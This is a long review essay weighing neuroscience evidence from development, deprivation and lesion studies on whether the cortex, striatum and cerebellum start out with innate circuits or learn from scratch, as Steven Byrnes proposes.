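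Much of this refinement occurs in the superior colliculus, which belongs to Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. The refinement involves many connections, so it doesn't look like one of his tallies with a few adjustable numbers. The colliculus still doesn't learn from scratch by his definition, because the chemical gradients give it a rough initial map. But activity-dependent wiring clearly also occurs outside the regions he thinks start out useless.

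### Brains that develop in silence

Researchers disagree about how much of the brain's wiring depends on spontaneous activity. A paper from Michael Crair's laboratory describes spontaneous patterns as necessary for the initial configuration of circuits for early behaviour, according to the abstract reproduced in Connolly's *Neurons Wire Together in Early Brain Development Through Spontaneous Activity*. Two experiments suggest that a good deal of wiring can form without these patterns.

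Verhage and colleagues (2000) bred mice without a protein that neurons need to release their chemical signals, so no synapse in these animals could transmit anything. Their brains nevertheless had normal layers, fibre pathways and synapses by late gestation. The neurons then degenerated, and the mice died at birth because they could not breathe.

This shows that synaptic signals are unnecessary for building the brain's overall structure, but it is much weaker evidence about the fine wiring of the cortex. A mouse's cortex forms most of its synapses after birth, and these mice were already dead by then. A synapse can also look normal under a microscope even if it joins the wrong two cells.

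Dániel Barabási and colleagues at Harvard tested whether working brain circuits can develop without neural activity. They raised zebrafish larvae in an anaesthetic that blocks nerve pulses, then washed it out. The fish could soon swim, and they followed moving stripes with 75% to 90% accuracy. *Nature over Nurture* contrasts this with current AI systems, which prune and strengthen their initial connections through activity. The zebrafish result is a clear case of useful wiring without learning. But the fish's reaction to moving stripes relies mainly on the midbrain and hindbrain, where Byrnes expects innate circuits. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment on a mammal's neocortex.

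### What an adult wiring diagram can show

In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a reconstruction of about a cubic millimetre of an adult mouse's visual cortex. The researchers recorded the activity of roughly 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then cut the tissue into thin slices, photographed them with electron microscopes, and traced about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses.

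With these data, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared connected pairs of neurons with pairs whose fibres passed close to each other without connecting. Neurons that responded to similar visual features were more likely to connect, within layers, between layers and between visual areas. Overlap between their receptive fields mattered much less, once the researchers had allowed for how close the fibres came. Schneider-Mizell and colleagues (2025) studied inhibitory neurons in the same tissue and found that many target particular types of excitatory cell.

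The tendency of similar neurons to connect varies across the cortex. *Relationship between functional structures and horizontal connections in macaque inferior temporal cortex* (2025) found that, in an area that helps monkeys recognize objects, many long connections join regions that respond to different things. The paper suggests that this makes the area more flexible.

An adult wiring diagram can't show how a pattern arose. The mouse had been using its eyes for about two months when the researchers recorded from it, and guidance molecules, retinal waves and visual experience could each lead similar neurons to connect. Ding and colleagues also trained artificial networks on a simple classification task, and the networks developed a similar pattern although no one had built it in. Only Ko's comparison of mice of different ages shows that the pattern is absent at eye opening and that neurons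 are tuned before it appears. In simulations, Sadeh, Clopath and Rotter (2015, *Processing of Feature Selectivity in Cortical Networks with Specific Connectivity*) found that connections between similar neurons amplify a preference the neurons already have.

The same kind of reconstruction from a newborn mouse, or from one raised in darkness, would be much more informative. Researchers would still need to know what the neurons respond to, because they can't tell from the diagram alone whether an irregular pattern is random or contains a useful circuit.

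### Is layer 4 locally random?

Byrnes's main argument for local randomness is based on a design called pattern separation. A very wide layer of neurons mixes its inputs in many random combinations through fixed connections. Some combinations happen to be useful, and the next layer learns which. He thinks this design may have evolved because biological neurons can easily train one layer of connections but have trouble passing error signals back through several layers.

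The best evidence that such mixing is random comes from fruit flies. Genetically identical flies have different connections in the mushroom body, where they learn associations. Byrnes suggests that tiny neurons called granule cells do the same mixing in the cerebellum, the hippocampus and layer 4 of many cortical areas, though he says he isn't sure about the experimental evidence in vertebrates.

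*Binocular matching of thalamocortical and intracortical circuits in the mouse visual cortex* (2016) comes close to a direct test in layer 4. In adult mice, visual neurons prefer stripes at about the same angle through either eye. To study how this match develops, the researchers recorded the input to single layer 4 neurons while showing moving stripes to each eye in turn. They then used light to switch off the surrounding excitatory neurons, leaving only the input from the thalamus. The table gives the average difference between the two eyes' preferred angles, which would be 45° if the angles were unrelated.

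| Inputs compared | Days 15 to 21 | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Thalamic input through one eye and through the other | 31° | 20° |
| Total input through one eye and through the other | 41° | 21° |
| Thalamic and cortical input, eye on the opposite side | 36° | 17° |
| Thalamic and cortical input, eye on the same side | 49° | 22° |

In the young mice, the input from the thalamus was already somewhat orderly, but the input from other cortical neurons was barely related to it or not related at all. This supports Byrnes's view that connections within a small patch of cortex start out more or less random, at least with respect to angle, though they might follow some other rule that the researchers did not measure. The mice had also been able to see for up to a week, so experience may have produced some of the order in the thalamic input.

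The changes with age fit his design less well. In pattern separation, the random layer keeps its connections and the next layer learns. But the inputs to layer 4 become orderly during the critical period, the limited time when experience has its strongest effect. Layer 4 seems to learn too, so the cerebellum may be a better example of pattern separation than the cortex.

The arrangement of angle preferences in the visual cortex also differs between species. In mice, neighbouring neurons prefer different angles, so a cell that samples a few of them at random would receive a mix of angles. In cats, ferrets and monkeys, neighbours mostly prefer similar angles, and the preferences change gradually across the surface. The commenter on Byrnes's essay was referring to these orderly maps, and noted that they are similar in species that have evolved separately for as long as 64 million years. These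 species share the map's general style, but its exact layout differs between individuals. Genes could therefore rely on neighbours being similar, but not on a certain spot preferring vertical edges.

The upper layers may not get their organization from layer 4. Nguyen, Lempel and colleagues (2025) report that when ferrets first open their eyes, layer 4 is less selective for angle than layer 2/3, and the spatial patterns of activity in the two layers are unrelated. They suggest that layer 2/3 may generate its own regular pattern. That would be innate organization in the neocortex beyond the input layer, though whether it is useful to the ferret is still unknown.

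### Firing sequences before experience

Some neurons in the hippocampus, called place cells, fire when an animal is in a particular spot. When a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire in order, and during later rest they often fire in the same order again, in bursts of about a tenth of a second. Researchers call this replay and think it helps to store the memory. In 2011 George Dragoi and Susumu Tonegawa reported that resting mice also had bursts that matched the order in which place cells would later fire on a section of track the animals had not yet visited. They called this preplay. It suggested that the hippocampus has a stock of ready-made sequences and assigns one to each new place.

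If so, the hippocampus would not be quite the blank memory device that Byrnes uses as his example. But the mice were adults with plenty of experience of other places, so their sequences might have come from earlier learning. Farooq and Dragoi (2019) therefore recorded from young rats, beginning the day after their eyes opened. At first, groups of neurons represented single locations without linking them into paths. Sequences resembling paths appeared during the third week after birth, whether or not the pups had practised on a track. The sequences during sleep did not begin to reflect where a pup had just been until the fourth week.

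The statistics are contentious. If five place cells fire in a burst, they can do so in 120 orders, two of which match the track exactly, one forwards and one backwards. On average, about 17 of every 1,000 random bursts would match by luck. Researchers allow for this by comparing the real bursts with shuffled ones, but the result depends on how they shuffle. If a network tends to repeat one order, for example because some cells are more excitable than others, a single lucky match with the track will count many times. Silva, Feng and Foster (2015) looked for preplay in rats and found no more than expected by chance, although they readily found replay after the rats had run. Grosmark and Buzsáki (2016) offered a partial reconciliation. In their recordings, fast-firing neurons kept much the same order before and after a new experience, while slower-firing ones changed their order to match the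 experience.

The brain organoids that UC Santa Cruz researchers described in 2025 had no earlier sensory experience that could have shaped their activity, yet they produced bursts in which some neurons fired in a consistent order. The researchers found similar sequences in slices of cortex from newborn mice, but not in flat cultures of cortical cells that they had separated and allowed to reconnect. The sequences therefore seem to depend on how the tissue grows.

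A consistent firing order need not contain any information about the world. For example, if activity spreads from one point, nearby neurons fire before distant ones. A randomly wired network can also repeat the same sequence, as long as its connections stay the same.

György Buzsáki compares such innate patterns to a dictionary of nonsense words, which acquire meaning when experience matches them to events. Byrnes considers this compatible with learning from scratch. He likens it to the lottery ticket hypothesis in machine learning, the idea that a large random network contains, by luck, smaller networks well suited to a task, which training brings out. A stock of ready-made sequences could similarly speed up learning by giving the hippocampus something to attach memories to. A sequence would count against Byrnes only if it helped the animal before any such matching, for instance by guiding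 a rat along a safe route it had never travelled.

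## Experiments and injuries that change what the cortex receives

In normal development, each area of the cortex receives the kind of signal it evolved to process, so an inborn function and a learned one can look the same in an adult. Abnormal input makes it easier to tell them apart. An area that learns its function should develop a different one when it receives different input, while an area with an inborn function should keep it or fail to work. Some researchers change the input through surgery or by controlling what an animal sees. Others study people who were born blind or who had a stroke around birth.

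### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex. A day after birth, the researchers destroyed the superior colliculus, a usual target of retinal fibres, and cut off the auditory input to the thalamus. These fibres then grew into the auditory part of the thalamus, which passed their signals to the primary auditory cortex along its normal connections.

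In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) examined the ferrets as adults. They mapped the stripe angle that each spot of cortex responded to most strongly, and counted pinwheel centres, the points around which neurons are arranged by the angle they respond to most. They also injected a tracer to find the clusters of cells connected to a given spot.

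| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning of single neurons to angle | Sharp | Equally sharp | No visual response found |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | None |
| Clusters of connected cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |

In the rewired cortex, patches of neurons with the same preferred angle were larger and less regularly spaced than in normal visual cortex. In the MIT News article *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, Sur says that input from the environment does not "write on a blank slate".

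The laboratory also rewired only one hemisphere in ferrets to test whether they treated these signals as light or as sound. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the ferrets learned to go one way when the normal hemisphere received a light and the other way when they heard a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it, they went the way they had learned for light. They could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones through the rewired pathway, though less sharply than through a normal one.

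Lesions confirmed that the ferrets relied on the rewired auditory cortex to respond to light. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that destroying the visual part of the thalamus made little difference to their performance. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex then greatly reduced their responses to light but not to sound.

The ferret experiment is good evidence for cortical uniformity, at least among the primary sensory areas. Evolution is unlikely to have given the auditory cortex a special circuit for detecting edges, so its tuning probably came from the visual input and from wiring or learning rules that both areas share. But it doesn't show that the auditory cortex starts out useless for hearing, because a network with preset weights for one task can still learn another. Makin and Krakauer add that nobody knows whether the prefrontal cortex, which is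 built differently, would have responded to visual input in the same way.

### Monkeys that had never seen a face

A more selective experiment leaves an animal's senses intact and removes one category of things from its experience. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) hand-raised three macaques without letting them see faces. Staff wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, though the three could hear and smell them. The three had toys and furry surrogate mothers, and staff played with them several times a day.

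By about 200 days of age, normally raised macaques have several patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to objects. The three deprived monkeys had only weak, inconsistent face patches or none. Their patches for hands, bodies and scenes were in roughly the usual places, and their maps of the visual field were normal. Their hand-selective areas averaged 311 cubic millimetres, compared with 202 in the normally raised monkeys.

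The deprived monkeys also looked more at hands than at faces in photographs that contained both, while normally raised monkeys looked more at faces. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that where monkeys look partly explains why face patches form. Young monkeys learn that faces are worth looking at, and look straight at them. Signals about faces therefore arrive mostly in the part of the temporal cortex that represents the centre of the visual field, and that part becomes selective for faces. Scenes extend into the edges of the visual field, so scene patches form elsewhere. The position of a face patch would then be predictable even though no gene specifies what a face looks like.

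An innate face area might instead have withered from disuse. Arcaro and colleagues consider this version of innateness so weak that it is almost impossible to test, and they note that nobody has found face-selective patches in newborn monkeys. But such withering does occur in the visual cortex, as in the angle maps of kittens deprived of vision for too long. The researchers did not measure the deprived monkeys' brain responses to pictures of faces until the monkeys were at least five months old, so they could have missed an early face area.

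The same problem affects the evidence about looking. The researchers waited until the monkeys were 90 days old before showing them pictures of faces, so the results don't rule out an earlier preference like the one in human newborns. Yoichi Sugita had also raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and other scientists cited his results as evidence that monkeys are born with a preference for faces. Arcaro and colleagues point out that the preference was not statistically significant in Sugita's deprived monkeys. That weakens the evidence for an innate preference but doesn't rule one out.

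*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that the deprived monkeys' face-selective regions never became as strong as normal, even after the monkeys began to see faces. This could mean there is a sensitive period for learning faces.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) got a different result with an artificial network. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, they removed every picture containing a face from the network's training data. The network still developed units that responded selectively to faces, although they were less specialized than usual, and it could tell faces apart about as well as a normally trained network. It had no built-in knowledge of faces, so it must have reused features it had learned from other things. So even if the masked monkeys had developed face patches, that alone would not have proved that the patches were innate.

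### Faces recognized by touch

People blind from birth have never seen a face, but they still have a face-selective area. In *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity*, Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) scanned congenitally blind people while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. The faces produced a stronger response than the other objects in the lateral fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, where sighted people's face area is.

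Other researchers have found similar responses using sound. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (*Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, 2022) trained congenitally blind adults to recognize faces with a device that turns images into sounds. After training, the fusiform gyrus responded more to the trained faces than to other images converted to sound. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (*Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, 2023) found a similar result with schematic faces.

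This result need not contradict the monkey experiment, because the blind participants lacked only visual experience of faces. They had spent their lives among people, could feel their own faces and perhaps those of relatives, and had heard people talk about faces. The monkeys could touch their own faces but had never dealt with anyone whose face they could see or explore.

Nancy Kanwisher, the senior researcher on the touch study, suggests in Medical Xpress (2020) that part of the fusiform gyrus may already be connected at birth to higher-level regions, and that these connections help determine what it becomes. If those regions deal with people, for example, this part would be well placed to learn about faces, whichever sense supplies the information. Without enough information about faces, as in the monkeys kept from seeing them, it would not become selective for faces. Genes would then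 determine roughly where the face area forms, but what it responds to would still depend on learning.

That would be compatible with learning from scratch, since Byrnes allows any amount of innate large-scale wiring. It also weakens Turner's argument that blind people's concept of a person should be in a different place, at least for faces.

Kanwisher's explanation has an advantage over the one based on where monkeys look, because people who have never seen can't have learned by looking straight at faces. But the large-scale layout of the visual field map may still influence where areas form in both blind and sighted people. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, report that even in people born without eyes, activity in the primary visual cortex is coordinated with activity in neighbouring areas in a pattern that follows this map.

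### Language after a stroke around birth

Most adults process language mainly in the left hemisphere. A large stroke there often causes lasting language difficulties, and *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language* reports that fewer than 24% of adults with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, recover fully within 18 months. By contrast, according to *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody*, children who have a large left-hemisphere stroke around birth usually develop language in the normal range, using regions of the right hemisphere that mirror the usual ones on the left.

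Recovery isn't always complete. Many of these children start to speak late and score below their peers for years, though much of the difference is linked to epilepsy. Among the four-year-olds studied in *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old Children*, those whose brain connections had shifted more towards the right had better language skills.

However, the right hemisphere normally has some role in language during childhood. *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing Persists* (Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues, 2022) compared 39 children aged 4 to 13 with 14 young adults as they listened to sentences. Young children use the right hemisphere for language more than adults do, and a weaker form of this pattern persists in adults. Makin and Krakauer add that damage to the right hemisphere around birth can also impair language. A stroke on the left may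 therefore increase the right hemisphere's existing role instead of giving it a new one.

These cases count against the idea that only the left hemisphere has the circuits for language. They don't show that either hemisphere starts out without such circuits, because both could have innate machinery for grammar. Healthy regions also can't take over just any function. Many children who have strokes around birth have lifelong disabilities, especially in movement. Byrnes could explain this by the brain's large-scale wiring, since a region can't learn to move a hand if it has no pathway to the muscles.

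### The visual cortex of blind people

In people born blind, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, listen to speech or do arithmetic. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* cites the response to Braille as support for Jaak Panksepp's view that the neocortex is essentially a blank slate at birth. *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017) reports that the visual cortex in blind people is also sensitive to the grammar of spoken sentences and the difficulty of equations, neither of which has much to do with vision.

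Activity in the visual cortex doesn't prove that blind people need it for these tasks. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled blind readers' errors in Braille. Makin and Krakauer are cautious about this result because these pulses disrupted reading more than pulses over the area that processes touch from the reading hand, which should be at least as important for reading Braille. The effects of repeated pulses can also spread to other parts of the brain.

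### Unmasking or a new function?

Makin and Krakauer argue that the cortex never reorganizes in the strong sense, even early in life. They call a change reorganization only if the area receives a new input or gains a new output, it performs a computation that the normal area can't, and the rest of the brain uses the result to guide behaviour. They think the famous cases show existing connections and abilities becoming stronger.

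One of their examples comes from mice, whose cortex has a separate patch for each whisker. After researchers destroyed one patch, neurons in neighbouring patches that already responded to its whisker became more responsive, but only when the researchers had plucked the other whiskers so that the mouse had to rely on that one. No other neurons in those patches began responding to it.

Cats born deaf are better than hearing cats at locating objects at the edge of the visual field. Cooling an auditory area that normally locates sounds temporarily removes this advantage, which suggests that the area can locate things by either sense. Cooling the primary auditory cortex has no effect on their vision. In blind people, many higher visual areas also seem to process the same kind of information as they do in sighted people. For instance, the area for visual motion responds to moving sounds, and the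 pattern of responses to different categories of sound resembles the pattern that pictures produce in sighted people.

Makin and Krakauer think even the ferrets only partly meet the three conditions, because detecting a light could use a general operation that auditory cortex normally performs on sounds. But a general operation that works on any input is roughly what Byrnes would expect from a learning system. The argument is stronger against the view that any patch of cortex can learn anything, which Byrnes does not need to claim.

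Comparing blind adults with sighted adults also leaves open whether an ability is inborn. An ability that sighted adults already have isn't new to the species, but they could still have learned it, since they have had decades to learn which sounds and sights go together. To find out what is inborn, researchers have to compare blind adults with newborns.

Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, using resting brain scans of 475 infants, 30 blind adults and 50 sighted adults. In sighted adults, activity in three higher visual regions is more closely coordinated with areas for hearing, touch and movement than with the prefrontal cortex. In blind adults and infants, it is more closely coordinated with the prefrontal cortex. In the primary visual cortex, infants fall between the two adult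 groups.

This suggests that blind people's visual cortex partly keeps a pattern of connections that vision would have changed. Makin and Krakauer can take that as support, since the inputs are not new. But the infants did not have the blind adults' specialized pathways. In blind adults, visual regions that respond to language are most closely linked to prefrontal regions that respond to language, and visual regions that respond to mathematics are most closely linked to prefrontal regions that respond to mathematics. In the infants, all the visual regions were less closely linked to the prefrontal language region than to the other two prefrontal regions. This comparison is less certain because the adult areas may not line up exactly with infant brains.

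Other researchers, including Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024) in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, defend a larger role for early experience. Xiao and colleagues accept the three conditions as a reasonable test of reorganization in the strict sense, but they doubt that stronger existing inputs can explain why the visual cortex of blind people responds selectively to some higher-level tasks, or responds differently as a task gets harder. They also report that blind people whose visual cortex responds more strongly do better on tests of grammar. The visual cortex's responses to speech and mathematics are stronger or more differentiated in people born blind than in people who lost their sight as adults. This difference is a good argument against the idea that vision normally just masks an existing ability. It doesn't show that the visual cortex performs the computations itself,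 since the visual cortex could be receiving the results from language areas.

### Content and location

An area that forms in the same place in everyone may contain no innate knowledge of what it processes, because inherited connections can bring the same kind of information to the same place. The blind participants' face area is therefore better evidence for innate wiring between regions than for an innate template of a face. Conversely, an area that takes on a new function may have started with useful content and lost it. The ferrets show that visual organization can develop in cortex that normally handles sound, but no one tested what that cortex could do before it received input.

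Testing what content the cortex starts with requires observing its first use. Removing the clouded lenses of children born with dense cataracts comes close to allowing this. Makin and Krakauer report that some of these children, as old as 12, could take in some visual information immediately after surgery. They were also susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines, like railway tracks, make one of two equal bars look longer. If a child's cortex interprets the lines as depth without having learned to, it has useful innate content.

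But dense cataracts still let some light through, and these children had spent years learning about space by touch and movement. The illusion might also come from simple interactions between nearby lines, with no knowledge of depth. Makin and Krakauer respond to the concern about leftover light by citing the zebrafish raised without neural activity, but that experiment mainly tested the midbrain and hindbrain.

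## Evidence on the striatum and the cerebellum

Most neuroscientists already think that animals learn in the striatum and the cerebellum, so Byrnes's claim about them is less surprising than his claim about the cortex. But a structure that learns could still start with useful connections and then improve them.

### The standard models of learning

The main cells of the striatum, medium spiny neurons, each receive thousands of connections from the cortex and thalamus. In the standard model, a connection becomes eligible for change when the incoming fibre and the neuron are active together, and dopamine then determines whether it strengthens or weakens. In one of the two main kinds of medium spiny neuron, a burst of dopamine after an unexpectedly good outcome strengthens the connection and a dip weakens it. In the other kind, the effects are roughly reversed.

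Reynolds, Hyland and Wickens (2001) let rats press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. The same stimulation strengthened connections from the cortex to the striatum, and did so most in the rats that had learned fastest to press the lever.

The cerebellum has a simpler layout. Mossy fibres bring signals from many parts of the brain and the spinal cord to the granule cells, whose own fibres run past the large Purkinje cells. Purkinje cells provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex. Each also receives one climbing fibre from the brainstem. David Marr (1969) and James Albus (1971) proposed that the cerebellum learns at the connections between granule cells and Purkinje cells. In Albus's version, the climbing fibre signals an error and weakens whichever connections were active at the time:

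change in strength = −(learning rate × error × activity of the incoming fibre)

In this design, only one layer of connections has to change.

Experiments on blinking support this model. A rabbit that repeatedly hears a tone before a puff of air to the eye learns to blink at the tone. McCormick and Thompson (1984) destroyed a small part of the cerebellum in trained rabbits. The rabbits stopped blinking at the tone but still blinked at the puff. As Byrnes would expect, the brainstem produces the reflex and the cerebellum is needed for the learned response.

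Neither model says how strong the connections are before learning. Byrnes has a separate argument that genes can't have set them to useful values.

### Why random mixing would require learning

Byrnes bases his argument in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* on pattern separation, the random mixing that gives the next layer many combinations of inputs to learn from. The mixing also separates similar inputs, which is where the name comes from. Several smells may activate nearly the same input fibres, with slight differences in strength, but after random mixing each may activate a largely different set of cells. In the fruit fly's mushroom body, about 2,200 Kenyon cells on each side do this mixing. If a tenth of them respond to any one odour, and the sets are independent, two odours activate 220 cells each but share only about 22. The fly can then learn about one odour with little effect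 on what it knows about the other. Marr and Albus saw the same advantage in the cerebellum, where each granule cell receives only two to seven inputs, according to *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*.

If the mixing is random, a granule cell in a given position responds to different combinations of signals in different animals. Genes therefore can't specify which granule cells the next neuron should respond to, and Byrnes concludes that this neuron has to learn before its output is useful.

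However, that conclusion doesn't always follow. In *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) simulated pairs of fly brains that received the same odour signals but had different random wiring. Each brain had 2,000 Kenyon cells, half of which connected to an output neuron. The odour responses of Kenyon cells in matching positions were almost uncorrelated (0.06 on average), but the output neurons responded almost identically (0.98), although the simulated flies had learned nothing. Adding up a thousand Kenyon cells evens out the randomness, just as two random samples of a thousand voters give similar results even if they have few people in common.

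Real insects show a weaker version of this effect. In six locusts, the responses of one identifiable output neuron to six odours had an average correlation of 0.66 between animals. In flies, a mutation that impairs learning makes the output neurons' responses more alike across individuals, so learning does not seem to produce the similarity. Some of these neurons also take part in innate behaviour.

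Genes could therefore link a neuron to a useful action even if its inputs come from randomly wired cells. But adding up the cells' activity discards most of the detail that pattern separation provides. In the simulation, the output neuron mainly reflects how strongly an odour excites the Kenyon cells overall, so it would respond in much the same way to a dangerous odour and a harmless one that excites them equally. To tell the two apart, the fly would have to learn which cells matter. *Olfactory navigation in arthropods* reports that flies without a mushroom body lose learned aversions to odours but keep innate ones, which suggests that other parts of the brain can produce innate reactions.

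### How random is the wiring?

The best evidence for random mixing used to be a 2013 study that traced about half the inputs to one Kenyon cell in each of 200 flies and found no pattern. In *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) used electron microscope images of a single fly's brain to trace the inputs to 1,356 Kenyon cells. A Kenyon cell has about five claws, each of which wraps around a swelling on an incoming fibre. They identified the fibre for 7,102 claws and compared these connections with those in 10,000 simulated brains in which each claw was connected to a random swelling.

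The real wiring was not fully random. A group of fibres that respond mostly to food odours supplied 1,916 claws, compared with about 1,422 in the simulations, and often converged on the same Kenyon cells. A second fly had a similar pattern. When the researchers reduced their data to the size of the 2013 sample, the pattern disappeared, so the earlier study was probably too small to detect it.

Zheng and colleagues then ran a simulation in which each claw was connected at random to one of its five nearest swellings. This produced about 1,891 claws for the food group and reproduced most of the convergence. The fibres and the Kenyon cells grow in particular places, but the connections within each claw's reach seem to be mostly random. This is very close to what Byrnes means by local randomness, and he had already said that in flies some inputs are more likely to mix than others.

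The pattern probably doesn't come from experience with odours. Hayashi, MacKenzie and colleagues (2022), in *Mushroom body input connections form independently of sensory activity in Drosophila melanogaster*, also found that fibres for a few odours important to flies are exceptions to random wiring. Fibres that carry food signals connect more often to two of the three main types of Kenyon cell, so a neuron that genes connect to those types could receive a crude signal for food before the fly has learned anything. This partial structure weakens Byrnes's argument by allowing some innate content, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a signal shared by a whole type of cell can't distinguish most of the odours a fly learns about.

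The evidence from the mouse cerebellum is harder to interpret. *Structured cerebellar connectivity supports resilient pattern separation* (Nguyen, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) reports a partial reconstruction that showed selective, redundant connections in both the input and output layers. Granule cells shared mossy fibres more often than they would if wired randomly. In simulations, this made the network more resistant to noise while hardly reducing the amount of information it could encode.

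But Han, Meral and Lichtman (2026), in *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*, found the opposite in another part of the cerebellum, where granule cells shared mossy fibres less often than expected by chance. They had complete data on only 53 granule cells. Eleven of these seemed to receive disproportionate input from one chemical type of mossy fibre and two from the other, but the cutoffs used would place about five cells in each group by chance. When analysed by mossy fibre ending, the connections looked close to random, though each ending contacted too few of the sampled cells for a sensitive test.

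Both studies used adult mice. Young granule cells grow extra branches that they later lose, so experience may have shaped some of the adult pattern. Genes can also preset the next layer only if the pattern is predictable from one animal to another, so non-random wiring alone isn't enough for innate knowledge. For instance, if neighbouring granule cells merely avoid sharing inputs, genes can't preset a Purkinje cell to respond to the ones that carry useful signals.

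Researchers also disagree about whether granule cells connect to Purkinje cells at random. Many granule-cell fibres pass within reach of a Purkinje cell without connecting to it. *Random innervation of cerebellar Purkinje cells* argues that chance determines which fibres connect, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found selective connections between these cells.

### Zones, late growth and life without a cerebellum

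Genes divide the cerebellum into zones much as they divide the cortex into areas. Purkinje cells form long stripes that differ in the genes they express, and each stripe receives climbing fibres from a particular part of the brainstem and sends its output to particular targets. *Stereotyped spatial patterns of functional synaptic connectivity in the cerebellar cortex* (Valera, Binda and colleagues, 2016) reports that granule cell input also follows patterns that depend on a cell's position and recur across mice, though they don't exactly match the anatomical boundaries.

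Byrnes can class the stripes as architecture, since they determine what kind of error a zone learns from and what it can influence. The recurring patterns of input are finer, which makes them harder to reconcile with his hypothesis. They could still be a general bias towards certain combinations of signals, and Valera and colleagues did not test whether they produce useful behaviour before learning.

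Kiessling and colleagues (2014) counted granule cells in the cerebellums of infants who had died in their first year, and estimated that about 85% of these cells form after birth in humans. Cells that form after birth can't contribute to anything a newborn does, but the circuits they form could still be innate.

A few people never develop a cerebellum. Yu and colleagues (2015) described a 24-year-old woman who had none. She could not stand without help until she was four or walk until she was seven, and her speech was hard to understand until she was six. As an adult she walked unsteadily and slurred her words slightly, but she was married and had a daughter. Byrnes notes that some people without a cerebellum live independently and have jobs.

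Such cases suggest that the rest of the brain can learn to do much of what the cerebellum does, but more slowly and less well. They don't show what a healthy cerebellum can do before any learning, because a child without one might walk late whether the circuits for balance are normally innate or learned.

Reis, Doba and Nathan reported in 1973 that electrically stimulating the cerebellum's output nuclei in cats can set off grooming, eating and attack. But the current may have spread to fibres passing through them, and the result doesn't show that these nuclei organize such behaviour naturally.

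The cerebellum fits Byrnes's hypothesis well. It has a plausible learning rule, in humans most of its neurons arrive late, and there is no counterexample as strong as the mouse's reaction to fox odour. The evidence that it starts out useless is mostly indirect, because experimenters have rarely examined what its circuits do before an animal has used them.

### A fixed order of grooming

The dorsal striatum (the caudate and putamen) presents a more specific problem. Laboratory rodents spend up to half their waking time grooming, usually in a flexible order, but they occasionally follow a fixed sequence called a syntactic chain. *Unilateral Lesion of Dopamine Neurons Induces Grooming Asymmetry in the Mouse* describes this sequence as starting at the nose and moving to the head, then the flanks, and finally the genitals and tail. In rats, this order occurs thousands of times more often than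 it would if the movements were ordered at random.

The sequence appears to be innate. Related rodent species have similar chains, and rats wash their noses before their flanks without anyone rewarding them for that order. John Fentress (1973) amputated the forelimbs of newborn mice and found that they later moved their shoulders in a normal grooming pattern, and licked at the moments when a paw would have passed the mouth. They could not have learned the pattern from the feel of a paw on the face.

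Kent Berridge, who later worked with Robinson on the salt experiment, helped test which parts of the brain the chain depends on. Rats that lost their motor cortex, entire neocortex or cerebellum groomed abnormally for a while but recovered their ability to complete the sequence. Only damage to the striatum permanently disrupted the order.

Cromwell and Berridge (1996) then mapped the effect by damaging different parts of the striatum. *Sensory Processing in the Dorsolateral Striatum* reports that the critical sites are in the dorsolateral part, towards the side of the structure. Rats with damage there changed the order of the steps or skipped some, although they could still make each movement.

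Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Some neurons in the striatum fire in a pattern related to the chain as a whole, according to *Sequential super-stereotypy of an instinctive fixed action pattern in hyper-dopaminergic mutant mice*. Mutant mice with unusually high dopamine perform the chain more rigidly than normal mice. *A groom with a view* (Markowitz, 2023), a commentary on recordings from mice, reports that groups of striatal cells together represent key features of grooming.

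These findings seem to contradict Byrnes, but the striatum may not store the sequence. Berridge (1989) separated the brainstem from the forebrain in rats and found that the rats could still produce the basic pattern, though less reliably. The brainstem may therefore store the sequence, while the striatum helps the rat to start it, or to finish it without switching to something else. That would explain why damage to the striatum disrupts the order of the movements but leaves the movements themselves intact.

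This explanation moves the program into Byrnes's Steering Subsystem, but it doesn't account for the striatum's contribution. If the striatum helps the first time a young rat attempts a grooming chain, it is useful before it has learned. Byrnes could reply that the brainstem produces rough chains at first and the striatum learns through practice to make them smoother. *Opposing Roles of the Dorsolateral and Dorsomedial Striatum* (Turner, Svegborn and colleagues, 2022) notes that control shifts to the dorsolateral striatum as a skill becomes a habit, and an adult rat has groomed many thousands of times.

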